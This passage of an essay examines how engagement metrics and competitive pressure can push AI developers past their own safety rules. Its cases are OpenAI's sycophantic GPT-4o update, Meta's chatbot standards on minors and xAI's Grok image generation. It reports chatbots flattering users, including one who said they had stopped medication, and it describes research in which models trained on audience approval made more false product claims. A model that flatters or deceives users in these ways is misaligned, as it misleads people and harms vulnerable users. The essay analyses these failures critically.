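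Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2011), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, repeated the analysis over a longer period with more kinds of safety problem, and again found more problems among drugs approved just before the deadline. They explained that an agency would accept worse decisions to meet a deadline because everyone can see a missed deadline and the punishment is quick, while the harm from a worse decision is uncertain, badly measured and may take years to appear. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees led them to suspect that the most affected part of the review was the last stage, when staff settle the label and the plan for managing risks.

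Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed that follow-up in *Time Enough for Safety*, arguing that it left out obvious confounding variables and contained clear errors. With cleaner data and plausible controls, they found that the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an economist at the FDA, which had an interest in the answer, but he and his colleagues had also been right about errors in the first paper. The dispute leaves the deadline effect unproven.

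Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) found a similar pattern without relying on the official deadlines. Their paper, *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, covers approvals in the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. December accounted for 18.6 percent of them, more than twice the average for other months, although no regulator they knew of had a year-end quota. Drugs approved in December had about 20 percent more reported adverse effects in both the US and the EU, and they did worse in years when December had a larger share of approvals. Cohen and colleagues took this as a sign that regulators rush to finish pending reviews before the year ends. They think regulators lean toward approval because people judge agencies by the number of drugs they approve.

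The researchers checked several other explanations. Drugs approved in December were no more novel than others, and companies did not seem to time risky applications for the holidays. With controls for disease and year, the US result is fairly weak (significant only at the 10 percent level), but the European one is firmer. Side-effect reports are also a rough guide to safety because popular drugs attract more of them, although controlling for use in the US data did not remove the effect. If the finding is right, a number can distort decisions even when nobody has made it an official target. Staff at an AI developer could therefore make launch decisions with daily user numbers in mind even if no launch rule mentions them.

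None of these studies shows that patients were worse off overall. Faster approval also gets useful drugs to patients sooner, and Cohen and colleagues say they could not observe that benefit. If regulators had been too cautious before, rushing might have helped.

### Why a launch test can miss a rare harm

A hospital can at least count the patients who went blind. An AI developer that compares two versions of a model in an A/B test may have no such count, even if it looks for one, because the test is too small. How many users a test needs depends on how common the outcome is and how much it changes. By convention, researchers want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power) and accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm (its significance level). For an outcome that moves from rate *p*₁ to rate *p*₂, the standard approximation for the number of users in each group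 is then:

*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

The table applies it to some hypothetical changes that a new version might cause, although the 0.07 percent in the last row is a real estimate from OpenAI.

| Outcome | Old version | New version | Users needed in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retention rises by one point | 50% | 51% | 39,000 |
| A severe harm doubles | 1 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 | 2.4 million |
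| A severe harm rises by a tenth | 1 in 100,000 | 1.1 in 100,000 | 165 million |
| A severe harm after ten such rises | 1 in 100,000 | 2.6 in 100,000 | 1.1 million |
| Signs of psychosis or mania double | 0.07% | 0.14% | 34,000 |

Suppose a developer runs a test just large enough to detect the change in retention, with 39,000 users on each version. If the new version doubles the rate of the severe harm, the expected number of cases is 0.4 in the old group and 0.8 in the new one. The most likely result in both groups is zero. Even if the people at the launch meeting read their data correctly, they would see a solid gain in retention and no sign of harm.

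Small increases are worse because they add up. Detecting a change that raises the risk of harm by a tenth would require 165 million users in each group, which is impractical even for ChatGPT. If the developer accepts ten such changes, the risk ends up about 2.6 times as high (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.59). Each test compares the new version only with the previous one, so none is likely to detect the increase. This could produce the drift toward the safety boundary that Rasmussen described, even among people who always work carefully.

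A developer might partly remedy this by comparing the latest version with the one from ten changes ago (fourth row). That requires about 1.1 million users in each group, which a large developer has. The developer would also have to keep some people on the old model for months and be willing to read the result. Those people would miss any real improvements made in the meantime.

### Harms that nobody counted

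OpenAI's own figures suggest that the harms developers miss are not always too rare to detect. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that around 0.07 percent of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users. Detecting a doubling of that rate would take only about 34,000 users in each test group. That is fewer than are needed to detect the one-point rise in retention, so a test large enough to measure retention would also have been large enough to detect the harm if someone had measured it.

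Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the *New York Times* investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. They reported that when users began having disturbing conversations in spring 2025, the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. Meanwhile, the rate at which people came back each day or week had become an important measure for the product team.

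OpenAI called the 0.07 percent figure an initial analysis and warned that a system looking for something so rare will flag some people wrongly. The figure also covers everyone who showed possible signs, including people whose symptoms had nothing to do with ChatGPT. But some mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that OpenAI might be understating the risk, since by some estimates 5 to 15 percent of people are prone to delusional thinking. False alarms would make a change harder to detect in an A/B test. If half the flags were wrong and only the genuine cases doubled, the flagged rate would rise from 0.07 to 0.105 percent, and the test would need about 112,000 users in each group, which is still easy for a company of OpenAI's size. The short duration of A/B tests is a more serious problem for harms that build up slowly.

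Once OpenAI measured the problem, it reported quick progress. Between the GPT-5 model of August 2025 and the update that October, compliance with its standards on a set of difficult mental health conversations rose from 27 to 92 percent. OpenAI also promised to add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the baseline safety tests for future models. These scores are imperfect metrics, since OpenAI wrote the standards and the clinicians who judged its models' answers agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. But OpenAI can at least weigh a rough measure of harm against a precise count of return visits.

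### Experiments on audiences and flattery

The hospital and drug evidence concerns people who respond to a number. Training can make a model respond to one too. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what happens when that number is an audience's approval. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, sell products, campaign for election candidates and write social media posts about news stories. For each product, candidate or story, a model wrote two messages, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o mini, picked the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning messages. In a second method, they also trained it to predict what the audience had thought of each message. GPT-4o then checked the messages for several kinds of harm, such as false claims about a product.

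The models were explicitly instructed to stay truthful, so the experiment directly tests whether they follow a written rule when training rewards something else. Harm increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. Training with the second method raised the share of Qwen's social media posts containing disinformation from 1.7 to 4.8 percent, and the trained model's posts beat the untrained model's in 57.5 percent of contests. In one sales pitch, the trained model said that a watch case was made of silicone, which was not in the product description. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media, which fell from 7.8 to 5.5 percent while its posts became more popular.

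Sales gains and dishonesty are less clearly linked in El and Zou's results than their headline figures suggest. They report a 6.3 percent rise in sales and a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing, but those numbers come from different training methods. With the method that produced the 6.3 percent sales figure, deception rose by 5.7 percent, from 2.28 to 2.41 percent of pitches. The sales figure is also a win rate, in points above an even split, and nobody bought anything. Under the same method, Qwen's false claims about products rose by more than half, from 0.9 to 1.4 percent, with almost no gain in sales. In that case the model didn't win sales by being dishonest, and some of the change may have come from the training process itself.

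Real people preferred the trained model in the one setting where El and Zou asked them, choosing its sales pitches over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56 percent). The bigger limitation is that training rewarded only popularity, and the rule to be truthful existed only as an instruction. OpenAI's reward signals also cover correctness and the Model Spec, so its models should follow their written rules more reliably, though how much more would depend on how heavily each signal is weighted.

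If developers reward approval, it matters whether people approve of the wrong things. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often 11 leading models endorsed users' actions. Their data included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged that these writers were in the wrong, but the models on average sided with them 51 percent of the time.

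Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments with 1,604 people in all. In the first, each participant read about a quarrel, imagined being the person at fault, and saw either a flattering answer from an AI or one that agreed with the forum. In the second, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds, without knowing that the researchers had set it up either to flatter them or not to. People who got the flattering version were more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, by 25 percent and 10 percent respectively in the live chats. They also rated its answers about 9 percent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

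A product team that looked at ratings and return visits would therefore have picked the flattering chatbot. Most of the harm would fall on the other party to the quarrel, who never sees the conversation and cannot rate it. But Cheng and colleagues measured what people said they would do, shortly after one session about a fairly minor conflict. They did not track who came back or who apologised. They documented the incentive but did not train a model on the ratings, so its effect on a commercial model has to be inferred.

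### Does usage measure usefulness?

OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company tracks whether users return because that "shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". This is partly reasonable, and the English hospitals offer some support for it. The National Audit Office found that shorter emergency waits had made patients more satisfied, so the measured goal was worth having, even though pursuing it did damage elsewhere.

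Usage can indicate whether a product is useful without reliably showing which of two versions is better. Most of the reasons people open ChatGPT are presumably practical, and they apply equally to both versions in an A/B test. The difference between the versions may be the flattery. Cheng and colleagues' participants would not have helped the team notice this, because they sincerely thought the flattering answers were better.

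More use also doesn't necessarily mean more benefit. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used it daily for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, on average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. Lonely or troubled people may turn to a chatbot more, so the heavy use may not have caused the harm. Even so, when time spent rises, some of the increase could come from the most vulnerable users.

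Safety and popularity do not always conflict. In a later account of its work on risks that only become clear over a conversation, OpenAI reported that users in internal tests had no meaningful preference between everyday answers produced with and without its new "safety summaries". A safeguard like that should be easy to approve at a launch meeting. The safeguards at risk are those that users notice and dislike, such as an answer that tells them they were wrong.

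## A rule kept on paper and overruled at launch

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of practice drift at an AI developer, because both OpenAI and its employees have described how the company came to release it. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. OpenAI (2025) had published a version of its Model Spec dated April 11, two weeks before the launch. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes the Spec's instruction "don't be sycophantic" and its explanation that the assistant exists "to help the user, not flatter them". Under the Spec, a factual answer should not change because the user has stated an opinion, and a user who asks for criticism should get a "firm sounding board", not "a sponge that doles out praise".

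### How the update passed review

OpenAI combined several changes in the update, including better use of user feedback, better memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In its May 2 post-mortem, OpenAI said its early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect.

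Thumbs-up data are especially likely to reward flattery because the person who asks the question also judges the answer. Someone rating an answer about a stranger's business plan has no reason to want the plan praised. *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (Lambert, 2025) quotes the AI researcher John Schulman, who thinks sycophancy probably results from having the same person ask the question and judge the answer.

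The candidate model did well in offline evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests liked it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but according to OpenAI they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. No launch evaluation measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not made their work part of the launch process. It launched the model because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", and later said this was the wrong call.

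The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd praise. When one of them jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law cites a more worrying report, in which a user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully."

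By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. To limit the damage, late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. It started a full rollback on Monday, April 28, which took about 24 hours.

### What employees added

OpenAI did not say in its post-mortem which usage figures it had looked at. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported some of this information in the *New York Times*, based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with OpenAI's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared for their jobs.

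Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said on the record that OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the product. Some colleagues objected at the time and asked why usage should matter.

Engineers had built many versions of the April update and picked a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in A/B tests, users preferred the answers from one of these, which staff called HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and thought it felt off, according to one of its members. It was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem of sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that performance metrics then "won out over vibes", but they do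 not say how many people told them this.

The Slack channel is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in testing. Both accounts could be literally true if the team discussed the problem on Slack but never entered it in the formal review. In that case, the people who approved the launch may have heard only a vague complaint about tone, much as NASA's senior managers heard a softened account of the O-rings. Or they may have known exactly what the team meant. Georgetown Law asked in July 2025 who had authorised the release, and neither OpenAI's post-mortem nor the *Times* account answers that question.

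OpenAI had also been training GPT-4o on user approval well before April, according to *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025). The *Wall Street Journal* article, which Low (2025) reposted as *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, describes a method that staff called "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Early versions trained heavily on these choices hardly improved on internal tests of science or reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public leaderboard where visitors choose between two models' answers. Daily active users also rose, and one person who worked on the model called the increase a "'wow' bump". Others said that some staff had warned that relying too much on these signals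 could make the model unsafe, but that engineers carried on because the results were so good.

### The version OpenAI went back to

OpenAI told users that the rollback had restored a version "with more balanced responses". That version, known internally as GG, dated from late March. After users complained about HH, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries take those updates to include GG, and report that OpenAI kept it to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding. *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a *Wall Street Journal* article syndicated in To Vima, also describes the model as still sycophantic after the rollback.

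GPT-4o therefore seems to have drifted in at least two steps, and OpenAI reversed only the second. GG looked balanced in comparison with HH, although it too fell short of the Spec. OpenAI later published figures that give an idea of the size of the gap. In early A/B tests of GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, sycophantic answers were 69 percent less common among free users and 75 percent less common among paying users than with the latest GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). That means GPT-4o was still flattering people three to four times as often as its successor. (The comparison cannot show how GPT-4o behaved before March, so some of the gap may be older than either update.)

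Safety researchers had meanwhile struggled to get OpenAI to adopt a milder measure. After their study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology linked the heaviest use to the worst outcomes, they suggested prompting people to take a break during very long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, in a passage of their *Times* article reproduced by the MIT Media Lab, that the researchers were unsure how hard to push the product team. Three employees said that some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI added the reminders only months later, after reports of severe harm. The objection was reasonable, but OpenAI had approved HH based on a small A/B test that did not measure harm.

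### What happened to the promises

On April 29, OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give long-term user satisfaction more weight. Long-term satisfaction is still a measure of approval, and a person who enjoys flattery could stay highly satisfied for months.

In its post-mortem three days later, OpenAI went further, promising to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to approve a model's behaviour explicitly before every launch. It would treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, based on testers' judgment if necessary, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good".

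OpenAI did introduce the tests. For GPT-5, it scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of prompts, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model (lower is better). Sycophancy also fell in live A/B tests, which is more convincing because a model can learn to score well with a particular grader. OpenAI's A/B tests of the April update had lacked a good measure of flattery.

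OpenAI took longer to address emotional reliance. It had named this as a safety concern in the post-mortem, but had no launch test for it when it released GPT-5 in August. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that when the company later ran a new test on the August model, only 51 percent of its answers complied with the policy on emotional reliance, compared with 98 percent for the model of October 3. OpenAI had built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the 51 percent figure is a poor guide to ordinary conversations. But the result does show that OpenAI had released a model with a serious weakness that its launch tests could not detect.

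In November, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.1 Instant had scored slightly worse than the October model on offline mental health tests, though still better than the August one. OpenAI released it anyway, so a worse score on a behaviour test does not automatically stop a launch, though the release may have been sensible given the small decline.

By spring 2026 OpenAI was testing models in long simulated conversations about mental health, self-harm and emotional reliance. The safety and health sections of its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) include those simulations but no sycophancy score. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), for the model that became ChatGPT's default in May, also has no sycophancy score in its sections on safety, robustness, health, hallucinations and bias. OpenAI did check live experiments with that model for undesirable responses on the same three topics and found no increase.

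The missing sycophancy score matters because the new default model used more personal information, and OpenAI had already found that memory could make flattery worse. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) reported that the model could draw on past chats, uploaded files and a connected Gmail account. But the model also asked fewer unnecessary follow-up questions, which a company interested only in longer conversations would be unlikely to want. OpenAI may still measure sycophancy without publishing the result. Its October 2026 update to make GPT-6 flatter some users less suggests that it was still monitoring the problem.

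The promise to let testers' judgment block a launch is much harder to check. System cards describe models that OpenAI released, so they can't show whether an uneasy tester has ever stopped a launch. To show that it had kept this promise, OpenAI would have to publish the behaviour team's verdict on each launch, including those where the team objected and was overruled.

### Code Orange

When the safer GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many users complained that it was cold, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. In October Altman said the old model "was causing some users harm that they really didn't want", but promised to keep it available to paying adults for the time being. OpenAI retired it on February 13, 2026. The company said publicly that few people still used it, while people briefed on the decision told the *Journal* that OpenAI had also found its potential for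 harm difficult to contain.

Also in October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. According to four employees with access to OpenAI's Slack, he wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo of goals, including raising daily active users by 5 percent by the end of the year. Schechner and colleagues report that OpenAI had also declared a "code orange" in the spring and used it to direct more resources to the sycophancy problem.

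Turley's message shows competitive pressure turning into a commercial metric, as staff who had been worried about Google now had a number to reach. But there is no evidence that the goal led OpenAI to weaken a rule or release a worse model. In the same month, as the pressure to grow increased, OpenAI made its written rules stricter by adding the section on respecting real-world ties to the Model Spec. It also described its improvements for users in distress.

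In December Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", the kind of data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. Tangermann concluded in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats* that OpenAI was pursuing engagement even if it meant more sycophancy, but the published parts of the memo do not say this. OpenAI said it had adjusted training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balances this feedback with expert review and extensive testing. Executives also overruled some employees who wanted more time to improve GPT-5.2, though the *Journal* does not say that their concerns were about safety. Despite the push for growth, ChatGPT missed a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

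### A winning metric or a missing test?

The April launch can be read as a case of OpenAI putting a metric ahead of a written rule. The Spec prohibited flattery and the team that knew the Spec best objected, but OpenAI released the model because users liked it. OpenAI's own post-mortem supports this account. There is less evidence that daily return rates decided the matter. Four employees said that HH did better on this measure, but none is on record as saying that it settled the decision. Thumbs-up rates and side-by-side preferences could have been enough.

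Lambert defends the other reading, that OpenAI made a training and evaluation error. He estimates that a developer checks hundreds of signals before a release, and that nearly all of them looked good for this one. Researchers habitually trust a measurement over a feeling, and OpenAI had no measurement of flattery. Lambert also wrote that user retention "isn't remotely on their radar" for the people who train model behaviour at the leading companies. That may be true of them, but Turley's product team was following retention closely.

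GPT-5 is the best evidence for Lambert's view. Once OpenAI could measure sycophancy, it trained its next major model to flatter users less, and released it even though some of them liked it less. If the company had cared only about engagement, it would have had little reason to do so.

But the missing test is only part of the explanation. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and OpenAI was already working on its own before the launch, so OpenAI could have delayed the launch. It also went back to GG to keep gains in capability, even after users had shown it the problem, and it gave in to customers and restored GPT-4o when it already had a better-behaved replacement. Neither decision required a usage metric, but in both OpenAI knowingly accepted the flattery to get something else it wanted.

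Most plausibly, the missing test made the April launch possible, and OpenAI's preference for measured results made the testers' warning easy to dismiss. If the missing test was the whole problem, the remedy is to build one and run it before every launch, as OpenAI did for GPT-5. This takes little effort and works, but only for failures somebody has already thought of. The improved process did not detect the August model's weakness on emotional reliance.

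If popularity can outweigh a known fault, another test will not be enough, because managers can accept a bad score as easily as they dismissed a bad feeling. Somebody needs the authority to stop a launch without proving the case in numbers. The order of the review matters too. In the *Times* account, the Model Behavior team tried HH after it had already won its A/B test, so the team was asking colleagues to drop the winning version. OpenAI could have the team record its verdict before anyone sees the usage figures, which would at least make it obvious when those figures had changed somebody's mind.

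## Rules written or loosened to raise engagement

In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI kept a strict rule and released a model that broke it. Critics of Meta, xAI and OpenAI have also accused executives of tailoring the rules to the growth they wanted. This is harder for outsiders to detect, because staff who follow a loose rule are complying with it. But if the rule becomes public, it can be better evidence than a model's behaviour, because somebody had to write it.

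### Meta's content risk standards

In August 2025 Reuters disclosed an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Staff and contractors used it to decide which answers were acceptable when they built and trained Meta's chatbots for Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. One rule allowed a bot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", according to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*. The rules did prohibit bots from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards.

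Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and deleted the passages on romance with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". He said those policies banned sexual roleplay between adults and minors, but admitted that Meta had enforced the ban inconsistently.

Stone's explanation is possible, since someone may have added bad examples to a very long document and the people who approved it may not have read them all. But the limit at age 13 makes a simple mistake less likely, because whoever wrote it had thought about how far a bot could go with a child of a given age. Markey (2025), a US senator who had urged Meta in 2023 to keep minors away from its chatbots, asked the company how examples got into the standards and who approved them.

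Horwitz (2025), in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, reported that current and former staff who had worked on the chatbots thought the policies reflected Meta's emphasis on boosting engagement. Two of them said that in 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, scolded product managers for rolling out digital companions too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on this. Neither person is on record as saying that Zuckerberg asked for the passages about children, and nobody has reported that a usage target led to them.

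In January 2026, New Mexico's attorney general, who was suing Meta over harm to children on its platforms, filed internal company messages in court. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes objections from early 2024, when Meta was releasing its AI companions. Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote that it was neither advisable nor defensible to let adults create romantic companions who were under 18. Antigone Davis, the global safety head, agreed. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that sexual interactions could become teenagers' main use of the companions, and asked, "Is that really what we want these products to be known for".

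Zuckerberg seems to have accepted some of this. According to one employee's message, he thought adults should not have romances with underage characters and companions should not have "explicit" conversations with at least younger teenagers. But he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to stress "choice and non-censorship", according to a summary of a meeting on February 20, 2024. In March an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for a way for parents to switch the chatbots off, but that the managers in charge of generative AI had refused, calling it a "Mark decision".

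Stone accused the state of cherry-picking. In posts reproduced in Daring Fireball's *Meta's Response to Reuters Report on 'Romance AI Chatbots' for Teenagers* (2026), he also argued that the documents contradicted the Reuters headline. He was right that they show Zuckerberg favouring a limit on explicit talk with young people. But they also show colleagues saying that Zuckerberg refused parental controls, which Stone did not address. Zuckerberg wrote none of the messages himself, so they are his staff's account of what he wanted.

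The meeting summary is the closest thing to evidence of policy relaxation at Meta, because somebody had proposed stricter rules and the chief executive asked for looser ones. But the reason recorded in the summary is free choice, and there is no mention of usage. It is also unclear whether the passage on romance with children replaced a stricter rule or was in the standards from the start. Drafts of the standards could settle that question. Hawley (2025), who chaired a Senate subcommittee on crime, opened an investigation the day after the Reuters report and demanded every draft, along with the names of the people who had changed the standards.

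Meta first updated its chatbots to block romantic conversations and talk of self-harm with teenagers, according to The Decoder, and in January 2026 it removed their access to AI companions until it had built a new version. In the New Mexico case, a jury awarded $375 million against Meta, and in August 2026 a judge added $567 million, as reported in Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids*. The jury found that Meta had hidden the full scope of the mental health harms its apps caused, but that finding does not address why Meta wrote its chatbot rules.

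### xAI and "user active seconds"

Elon Musk's company xAI, since renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, always marketed its Grok chatbot as edgier than its rivals. At first, though, it told several teams to skip sexual material when they reviewed Grok's conversations, so that the model would not learn to produce it. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users* (Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, *Washington Post*, February 2026) describes how this changed. The reporters interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of xAI and of X, Musk's social network, and obtained internal documents.

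Musk left his government post in May 2025 and began spending much of his time at xAI. Two people said he repeatedly promoted a new metric in meetings, "user active seconds", which measured how long people spent talking to Grok. By that summer, according to two people, xAI had stopped skipping sexual material. One person who worked on the image generator often saw users ask Grok to "undress" someone, and estimated that it complied about 90 percent of the time. The new metric may not explain the whole change, because xAI had already asked staff to sign a waiver accepting exposure to sexual content weeks before Musk officially left government.

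The best evidence of a rule written for engagement is in the instructions for Grok's AI companions, where xAI explicitly told them to hold people's attention. The *Post* found the instructions in source code from Grok's website and verified them. xAI told Ani, a flirtatious anime-style character, to be possessive and expect the user's "UNDIVIDED ADORATION", and told another companion to rescue a stalled conversation with "a fun question or a random story". No rule like OpenAI's "No other objectives" prevented such instructions.

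Safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, two people said. The staff also struggled to find out which team at xAI to contact, a gap between units like the one Snook found in the helicopter shootdown. xAI's own safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. Three senior staff responsible for safety and model behaviour announced in early December that they were leaving.

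That month xAI built its image editor into X, which let anyone with an account alter a photo of a real person. X had mostly caught child abuse images by matching them against a database of known ones, a method that cannot recognise newly generated images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children. In *Inside Grok's pivot to porn*, Dodds calls the nonprofit a longtime critic of Musk.

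Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok", that Grok refused illegal requests, and that xAI immediately fixed any failure caused by hacking. The company first limited image generation to paying users, then promised to block images of real people in revealing clothing where such images are illegal. But Siddiqui and colleagues found that users in the United States could still make them in the Grok app. Musk, xAI and X did not respond to the *Post*'s detailed questions.

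Grok's average daily downloads from January 1 to 19 were 72 percent higher than in the same period of December, and the app climbed from dozens of places below ChatGPT into the top ten free apps on Apple's store. Some people probably downloaded it because of the scandal, and downloads are not the metric Musk was promoting. The *Post* has strong evidence that xAI loosened its rules and that Musk wanted people to use Grok more, but no one has reported that xAI released the image editor to raise "user active seconds", so that link is an inference.

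Several governments have since alleged a commercial motive in court or in formal letters. In January 2026, 35 attorneys general wrote to xAI that it had designed some of this behaviour as "a feature, not a bug", according to Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don't Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*. The City of Baltimore (2026) sued in March under its consumer protection law. Virginia and Oregon sued on November 23, claiming that executives allowed the images in order to raise Grok's market share, according to The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot's generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026).

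The Virginia and Oregon complaints draw heavily on news investigations, according to Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, so their evidence on motive partly repeats what reporters had already found. Virginia also cites xAI's own published instructions to Grok, in which the company told it to "assume good intent" and that words such as "teenage" did not necessarily mean underage. These written rules resolved doubt in favour of producing the image. The company replied that sexual content involving minors is abhorrent and has no place on Grok, and that it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" misused the tool. As of early December, the courts had not ruled on either state's allegations, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation*.

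### OpenAI's plan for erotic conversations

OpenAI had avoided explicit material since ChatGPT launched, according to TechSpot, but in October 2025 Altman announced a looser rule that would let verified adults get erotica from the chatbot. OpenAI planned to release this "adult mode" in the first quarter of 2026. When critics objected, Altman answered that OpenAI was not the "moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

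The evidence of a growth motive is weakest here, because no document or employee has linked the plan to the "Code Orange" target for daily users. The timing is still suggestive, since Altman announced the plan in the same month as the target, and people who talk to a chatbot about sex might well use it more.

OpenAI's advisers had two main concerns about ChatGPT's "adult mode", according to OECD's *OpenAI Faces Backlash Over ChatGPT 'Adult Mode'* (2026). They feared that users would become unhealthily attached to the chatbot, and pointed to suicides already linked to such products. They also feared that unreliable age checks might let millions of minors through. One adviser warned that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach", according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI pauses ChatGPT erotic mode "indefinitely"* (2026). Some employees and investors also objected.

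OpenAI delayed ChatGPT's erotic chat feature twice. In late March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had shelved it indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the decision to opposition from those three groups. OpenAI confirmed the hold but said it was refocusing on other products, the same reason it had just given for closing its video app Sora. It also wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026).

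If OpenAI's explanation is right, competitive pressure helped keep the stricter rule in place. Tech Newsday linked OpenAI's refocusing to stronger competition from Anthropic and Google, and a company under such pressure may drop a risky side project to work on its main product. That would be poor protection in the long run, because OpenAI has paused the plan without renouncing it and could resume it as soon as it had staff to spare, whatever the research found. In September 2026, the feature still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

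### The case for adults' freedom

Altman's argument should be taken seriously because adults can legally read and write erotic fiction, and it isn't clear whom a refusal protects when the only person involved wants it. A blanket ban also exists partly because a chatbot can't tell adults from children, so better age checks would remove one of the reasons for it. Some safety researchers recommend dropping hospital rules that do little good, and the same reasoning could apply to this ban. If more people then used ChatGPT because it had stopped refusing reasonable requests, that growth wouldn't be evidence that OpenAI had done anything wrong.

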